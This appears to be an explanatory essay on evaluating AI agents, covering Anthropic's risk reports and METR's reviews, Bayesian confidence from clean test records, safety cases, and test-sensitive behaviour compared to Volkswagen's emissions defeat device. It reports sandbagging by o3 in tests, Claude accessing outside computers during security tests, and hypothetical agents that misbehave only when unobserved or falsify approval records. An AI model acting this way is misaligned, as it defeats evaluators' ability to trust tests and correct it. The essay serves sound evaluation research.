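Anthropic's risk reports combine evidence of inability with other kinds of evidence, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed them since the first, which was a trial run. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that this conclusion covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a specified scope. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

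In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, assessing a version from February 11 and a revised one from March 3. METR (2026) could read five passages that the public could not, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research and development. Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review. Barrett and colleagues had no such exchange with DeepMind and had to fill gaps in the case themselves.

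Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. The main claims fall into four groups by the kind of support they provide:

| Support | Anthropic's claim |
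|---|---|
| Limited capability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Observed behaviour | Expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the company's alignment assessment makes severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about unlikely |
| Training | Earlier models and deliberately adversarial training runs suggest that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and the training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it |
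| Monitoring and other safeguards | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment |

Anthropic is most confident in its safeguards against problems that it knows about or that appear only sometimes. The safeguards offer weaker support if a model is misaligned in every context without anyone knowing, so the argument has to rely more on the model being unable to act covertly or on such misalignment being absent. Anthropic says this could fail mainly if its models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

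The overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

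The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Even so, their verdict shifts the basis of the conclusion from the four kinds of support Anthropic presents to mainly one, limited capability. That support weakens with each more capable model, as it does in DeepMind's case. Unless the other kinds become stronger, the argument will eventually fail, although no test may show exactly when.

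A search that finds no incidents is also evidence only about the transcripts it covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had a real connection by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident. This one involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before METR reviewed the report on that model in March.

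Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search. A reviewer other than Claude would make it better still, since Claude may overlook the same things when reviewing transcripts as it did when producing them.

Outside readers often have to take such conclusions on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alongside the review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most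 informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that a more basic problem is that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" are hard to combine. Suppose a safety case gives some confidence in a system before testing, and the system then runs for a long time without failure. An ordinary Bayesian calculation of the resulting confidence needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can defend in detail. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a more cautious method, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs and the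 calculation uses the most pessimistic prior compatible with them. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues later applied this method to self-driving cars.

Suppose the shop's argument about its payment system justifies a confidence of φ that the violation rate is at most q. The shop needs to show that the rate is at most p, a less demanding figure. The most pessimistic prior puts every good agent exactly at q, where it is most likely to have spoiled the record, and every bad agent just above p, where it is most likely to have passed. After n independent conversations without a violation, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

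φ(1 − q)^n / [ φ(1 − q)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n ].

Let φ be 80%, q one in 10,000 and p one in 1,000. An agent at q has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a violation, and an agent at p has a 5% chance. The confidence therefore rises from 80% to

0.8 × 0.741 / (0.8 × 0.741 + 0.2 × 0.050) ≈ 98.4%.

The argument and the tests both contribute to this figure. If prior confidence in the payment system were no more than 10%, the same clean record would support only 62% confidence.

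The argument made before testing must also support a stricter rate than the shop needs. If it justified 80% confidence only in the target rate of one in 1,000, q would equal p and confidence would stay at 80%, however many clean conversations followed. Under the most pessimistic prior, the good and bad agents would then behave almost identically, so the tests could not tell them apart.

The calculation assumes that the agent breaks the rule as often in tests as in use. To see how much depends on this, set aside one of the 20 percentage points of doubt for an agent that behaves perfectly in tests and breaks the rule often with real customers:

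| Clean test conversations | Confidence without that possibility | Confidence with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96.7% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 79.9% |

A longer clean record eventually lowers the guaranteed confidence. An agent that breaks the rule once in 10,000 conversations should break it about three times in 30,000, so a perfect record of that length starts to suggest that the agent is test-sensitive, the only kind in this calculation that would always produce such a record. If the shop had 80% confidence that the agent would never make an unapproved payment, its confidence would instead level off at about 98.8%. A payment system that makes unapproved payments impossible could justify that 80% confidence.

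### What established practice would add

In aviation, much of the prior argument comes from how engineers designed and built the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have largely left this part out. Developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe to fly and test flights are only one step. In established practice, work on a safety case starts with the design, continues until the system goes out of use, and is based on an assessment of hazards and risks.

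Feakins and colleagues give examples of other departures. One proposed argument about cyberattacks attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no explanation of how the evidence supports it. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid rigid rules. A third would have reviewers read each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

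These differences matter because AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries. That record is no reason to expect the same results if the methods behind it are missing. The danger is what safety engineers call paper safety, a document written to justify a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt makes the related argument that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

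Anthropic's August report partly answers their criticism, because it uses evidence about how the company trained its models as well as how they behave. But Anthropic itself claims only that the training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load at which the wing breaks, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data alters what a model will do when nothing in its input suggests that it is being monitored. Evidence from development would broaden an AI safety case, but for the model itself it may not provide the strong prior that the Bayesian calculation needs.

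Established practice is easier to apply to everything around the model, including its permissions, the software that blocks its actions and the people who approve them, because engineers have assured systems of that kind for decades. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state in advance which events would require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a change in how people use the system. For the refund agent, these events could include a new model version, added memory and a single unapproved refund that got past the payment system.

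## Where each method assumes a cooperative subject

A PAC bound, a model-checked Markov chain and a safety case can all start from the same observation, that the refund agent attempted no unapproved payments in 3,000 test conversations. To say anything about customers, each has to assume that the agent is to some extent a cooperative subject, one whose answers do not depend on who is asking, when, or why. That definition combines conditions that can fail separately, and evaluators also need a condition about their records:

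1. The agent's answer does not depend on when someone asks.
2. It does not depend on whether the question is part of a test.
3. It does not depend on what anyone will use the answer for.
4. The record shows what the agent did.

(Who is asking matters mostly as a clue to whether this is a test and what the answer is for.)

An agent can breach one condition while meeting the others. It might answer most tests honestly but fail on purpose when it learns that a high score would prevent its release, as o3 sometimes did. That breaches the condition about use, even though it happens only in tests. An agent that writes false notes of approval breaches the condition about records, even if it writes them as often in tests as in use.

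### Breaches without intent

A system can breach any of the four conditions without intending to. For example, an unannounced update by the provider breaches the condition about timing. An agent that had learned from human writing to be more careful in letters to regulators than in casual chat would breach the condition about use.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the other two. In one experiment, researchers evolved digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and tried to keep out the fastest copiers by measuring copying rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except in those episodes. In another, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object, so the people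 giving feedback saw a false record of what it did.

Intent matters mainly because it affects where the breaches occur. Suppose there are 20 kinds of large refund request, and the evaluators thoroughly test 18 of them. They initially see a 20% chance that the agent mishandles exactly one kind and an 80% chance that it mishandles none. If a fault would arise by accident, and so be equally likely to affect any kind, passing every test reduces the chance of a fault to 2.4%. If someone who knew the test plan would put the fault in an untested kind, the chance is still 20%. In a commercial example, HP's printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges in tests and began to reject them only several months after a firmware update, a delay that Kovařík and colleagues say made detection less likely.

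Selection can have the same effect as intent. The experimenters removed organisms that copied quickly during the tests and kept those that copied quickly only outside them. The shop could make the same mistake by rewriting the agent's instructions after every violation and launching the first version with a clean record, because this favours versions whose faults the tests miss.

### The Volkswagen emissions software

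Volkswagen's diesel cars are a good test of this definition because the engine software had no aims of its own, though the company did. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. Their software detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

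Regulators ran the official emissions test on a chassis dynamometer, rollers that let a car's wheels turn while the car stays in place, and the driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure. Researchers at West Virginia University found that real-world emissions differed from the test results. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Volkswagen first denied using such software, then admitted it in September 2015. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

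The software broke only one of the four conditions, the one about tests, but that was enough to make the results useless as evidence about emissions on the road. The other three held, since the instruments measured the exhaust correctly, a repeat test a year later would have given much the same result, and the software did not respond to what regulators would do with the figures.

Other diesel cars are harder to classify. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many of the manufacturers did not hide the software that reduced emissions controls but argued that it was exempt. US law also allows software to reduce emissions controls in some cases, such as when this is necessary to protect the vehicle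 from damage, according to the plea agreement between Volkswagen and the Justice Department.

If every official test takes place in a warm laboratory, a car that reduces its emissions controls in cold weather will produce misleading results in the same way as Volkswagen's cars did, even though it is responding to the temperature and not to the test. The condition about tests must therefore cover any circumstance that differs systematically between tests and use. Whether the manufacturer had a good reason for the design matters to a court, but in either case the laboratory results don't show what the car emits on the road.

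### Software doping

Computer scientists use the term software doping for hidden functions that serve a manufacturer or another favoured party against the interests of users or society. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) gives formal definitions of software doping that leave out intent because it is so hard to establish. For instance, an iPhone update that disabled phones after unofficial repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch.

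Under one simple definition, a program is clean if its output on standard inputs stays the same despite certain changes that shouldn't matter. For example, a clean printer prints an ordinary document the same way with any compatible cartridge. But software like Volkswagen's meets this definition if the only standard inputs are those of the official emissions test, because the definition doesn't limit what the program does with other inputs.

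D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also compare behaviour in the standard test with behaviour near it. Write S(i) for the program's output on a standard input i, and S(i′) for its output on any other input i′. A program with one output per input is robustly clean if

d_out( S(i), S(i′) ) ≤ κ_o whenever d_in( i, i′ ) ≤ κ_i,

where d_in and d_out measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are. In other words, inputs close to the test must produce outputs close to those in the test. If a program's outputs vary, each possible output for one input must have a close match among those for the other. The two distances, the two limits and the list of standard inputs together form a contract, which someone has to agree on in advance.

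In their toy example, a car's throttle x ranges from 0 to 2, but the official test covers only values up to 1. An honest controller emits x/2 units of nitrogen oxides, while a doped one does the same up to 1 but emits x²/2 above that. Both emit 0.5 units at a throttle of 1, but at 2 the honest controller emits 1 unit and the doped one emits 2. If the contract covers the whole range and allows outputs to differ by at most 1, the doped controller breaks it, because its emissions rise by 1.5 units between throttles of 1 and 2.

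Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried this on a Nissan NV200 with a Renault diesel engine. Their contract covered driving within 15 km/h of the official speeds and allowed emissions to differ by up to 180 mg per kilometre.

| Test drive | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Difference from the official cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 180 | – |
| Harder acceleration | 204 | 24 |
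| Speed varied in a wave of up to 5 km/h | 584 | 404 |

The last drive broke the contract, although its average speed was almost the same as the official cycle's. This shows that the car's emissions depend heavily on small changes to the test, but it doesn't explain why.

A single failed test of this kind proves that the car violated the contract, but passing every test does not prove that it is clean, because the definition covers all the outputs a program could give and testers see only one at a time. The contract also covers only speeds within 15 km/h of the official cycle, so software that switched modes only outside that range would still be robustly clean.

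The choice of distance also matters. Biewer and colleagues compare inputs only by speed, so two drives with the same speeds count as identical even if the driver turns the steering wheel in only one, and the definition requires similar emissions from both. But their tests ran on rollers, where the driver does not steer, so they could not expose software that changed modes whenever the steering wheel turned.

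A later paper, *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023), automates the search for drives that are likely to break the contract and extends the idea to AI systems that make decisions about people. In a hypothetical example, a monitor warns a university employee if an automated system gives very different scores to similar applicants.

### From cars to AI systems

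Ferrara (2026) applies the Volkswagen comparison to AI in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*. He defines a defeat device by three conditions. Some property of the inputs occurs at different rates in tests and in use. The model behaves differently depending on that property, and nobody has disclosed this. The model also does better on the test's stated criterion in tests than in use.

Like D'Argenio and colleagues' definitions, Ferrara's doesn't require intent. He means to exclude models that simply do worse on unfamiliar inputs, but his formal definition doesn't clearly exclude them. The refund agent with the gift-card weakness satisfies all three parts of the definition, because large gift-card refunds are rarer in tests than in use, the agent handles them differently and nobody has disclosed this, and its record is better in tests. The definition is too broad for assigning blame, but it suits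 an evaluator who wants to know whether a test result will hold in use.

The company that makes a model can also breach the condition about tests. Ferrara describes how Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public leaderboard, in April 2025. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one.

To find such differences, Ferrara proposes keeping the task fixed and varying one kind of cue at a time: the wording, the technical metadata, who seems to be asking, how typical the inputs are, and signs of oversight. A large change in behaviour would show which kind of cue the model reacts to. He has not yet tested the method, and he acknowledges that it would miss a model that reacts to any other kind. For the refund agent, the hardest cues to vary would be those that only real use supplies, such as a customer writing back a week later to say the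 money has arrived.

### Three certificates from the same conversations

Suppose a tenth of conversations, both in tests and in use, involve a request for more than $200. In tests, the agent always gets approval. With real customers, it attempts an unapproved payment in a fifth of these cases, or 2% of all conversations. The evaluators don't know this, and they write three certificates before launch. The first is a PAC bound:

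> The agent attempted no unapproved payments in 3,000 test conversations. If it attempted them in more than 0.1% of such conversations, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%. Therefore, with 95% confidence, it will attempt unapproved payments in at most 0.1% of conversations with customers.

The first two sentences are true. The inference to customers fails because it assumes the agent follows the same rule with them. The true rate is 20 times the bound.

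The evaluators also fit a Markov chain to the test conversations, with the same counts and smoothing as before:

> After a large request, the test conversations contained 299 moves that left the request open, 298 safe endings and no unapproved payments. In the smoothed chain fitted to these moves, the probability of ever reaching an unapproved payment is 0.33%. Therefore, when a customer makes a large request, the agent has about a 0.33% chance of attempting an unapproved payment.

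Again, only the last sentence is false. The model checker's calculation is right for the chain, but the true probability with customers is 20%, which is 60 times the calculated figure.

The last certificate is a short safety case:

> The agent attempted no unapproved payments in 3,000 test conversations, so it rarely attempts them. The payment system rejected forged codes in all 500 trials, so it blocks such attempts. Staff found the unapproved payment within a day in all six trials, so they will take no more than a day to find any that gets through. Therefore, unapproved payments will cost the shop less than $1,000 over three months.

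The observation in each sentence is still true, but the claim that the agent rarely attempts such payments is false. The claims about the payment system and the staff may still be true, because the evidence for them does not come from the agent's behaviour in tests. The conclusion may still hold, but it now depends entirely on those claims.

The payment system also has to withstand far more attempts than the evaluators expected. If the shop handles 500,000 conversations in three months, the agent makes 10,000 attempts, but the evaluators expected at most 500, based on the PAC bound. The 500 failed trials alone cannot rule out a system that lets through 0.6% of attempts, which would mean 60 payments instead of three. At $300 each, the loss would be $18,000 instead of $900, unless staff found the first payment within a day and the shop then stopped the agent.

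### Motives and behaviour

A PAC bound requires the agent to behave the same way in tests and in use, but it doesn't require good motives. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a simple game. A company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 tasks only if it never misbehaves in the tests. The assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, in which case it aims to write insecure code after release.

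If a misaligned assistant cannot tell tests from use, it must misbehave at the same rate in both. When it gains nothing from tasks that it does properly, its best rate is about one in 1,000. This gives it a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times in use. A PAC bound from 1,000 clean tests would put the rate of misbehaviour at no more than 0.3%, which is correct even for this assistant.

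The evaluators' beliefs about its motives depend much more on what they assume. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are:

| Assumed behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Odds of misaligned to aligned |
|---|---|
| Misbehaves in 1% of tasks, whatever the consequences | Less than 1 to 20,000 |
| Chooses the best rate but cannot recognise tests | About 37 to 100 |
| Recognises every test | 1 to 1 |

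If the company could make its tests indistinguishable from real use, it could bound how often the assistant misbehaves without knowing the assistant's motives. But Kovařík and colleagues warn that this result also assumes evaluators can recognise misbehaviour. An assistant could write insecure code in every test without being caught if the flaw looked like an honest mistake or nobody noticed it.

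### Where each assumption enters

The table shows what each condition of cooperation amounts to in the three methods.

| Assumption | PAC learning | Model checking of a learned model | Safety case | Can behaviour alone reveal a breach? | Other evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer does not depend on when someone asks | The violation rate stays the same after sampling | The moves between states, or their probabilities, stay the same | Past tests are evidence about the present agent | Yes, if evaluators repeat the tests after a change, but not in advance | A fixed model version, no lasting memory, notice of updates |
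| It does not depend on whether this is a test | The agent follows the same rule in tests and in use | The model can leave out signs of a test | Good behaviour in tests is evidence about real use | Only if the tests vary the sign that matters, or evaluators have records of real use | Analysis of the system's internals, limits on what it can observe |
| It does not depend on what the answer is for | The agent does not choose its answers to win approval | The agent's moves do not depend on who will study the trace | A low score on a dangerous task shows inability | Sometimes, if evaluators change the stated purpose and the system believes them | Knowledge of what its training rewarded, analysis of its internals |
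| The record shows what the system did | The labels are correct, or their errors are limited | The program assigns each step to the right state | Logs and reports are accurate | Not from that record alone, but comparison with an independent one can | Inspection of the logging software, logs that the system cannot alter |

The methods also make assumptions unrelated to cooperation, such as that real customers resemble the test customers and that a Markov chain has suitable states.

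Evaluators can sometimes weaken an assumption instead of supporting it. For example, manipulation-proof audits allow a company to change its model after the audit as long as the earlier answers stay the same. The non-identifiability theorem limits how far evaluators can weaken the condition about tests.

In the Volkswagen case, investigators could also examine the software. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software recognised a test cycle from time and distance, partly by using technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared. They then wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for the same mechanism and found 406 potential defeat devices. But the search relied on knowing what the mechanism looked like in code that engineers had written. Nobody can yet search a language model's weights as reliably for a mechanism that recognises tests.

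### The objection from ordinary science

Someone could object that all empirical science assumes a stable subject, so it is unfair to demand more of people who test AI systems. A chemist who measures the melting point of tin assumes that tin will melt at the same temperature tomorrow, and when nobody is measuring it. No experiment can prove this, yet chemists report the melting point without stating the assumption.

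The objection is right that the logical gap is the same and that evaluators cannot be expected to close it with certainty. But chemists have support for their assumption from outside the experiment. They have a theory of why metals melt, and people have used tin so long and so widely that someone would have noticed if it behaved differently outside laboratories. A long and accurate record of real use could give evaluators some of the same support for their assumption about an AI agent, but a new agent has no such record.

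An agent that can predict what evaluators will check can misbehave only in the conditions they won't check. Clean results from the checked conditions then give no reassurance about the rest, as in the example of the 20 kinds of refund. Chemists measuring the melting point of tin don't face this problem, because nothing adjusts the tin to suit their test. Impurities and pressure can change the melting point, but these effects are no more common in the conditions chemists neglect than in the ones they test, so varying the conditions is a good way to find them.

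Publishing a test can also weaken it. As Contag and colleagues explain, regulators standardised and published the emissions test so that independent parties could run it fairly and transparently. But manufacturers then also knew exactly what their software had to recognise. Evaluators who publish their tests of language models face the same problem, because later models may learn from the descriptions.

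Other fields already deal with subjects that respond to the observer. Kovařík and colleagues mention computer viruses that try to detect honeypots (decoy computers set up by antivirus companies) and stay harmless on them. The companies respond by making the decoys more realistic. Tax inspectors and auditors face similar problems, so they use unannounced visits and independent records instead of relying on how people behave when they expect an inspection.

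An evaluator may still be able to assume that a simple AI system won't act strategically when tested. Kovařík and colleagues would require compelling evidence that its relevant abilities are limited and that no selection pressure could make it behave as if it were strategic. The shop's evaluators would struggle to show either for an agent built on a current language model, especially if they had already revised it several times to pass their own tests.
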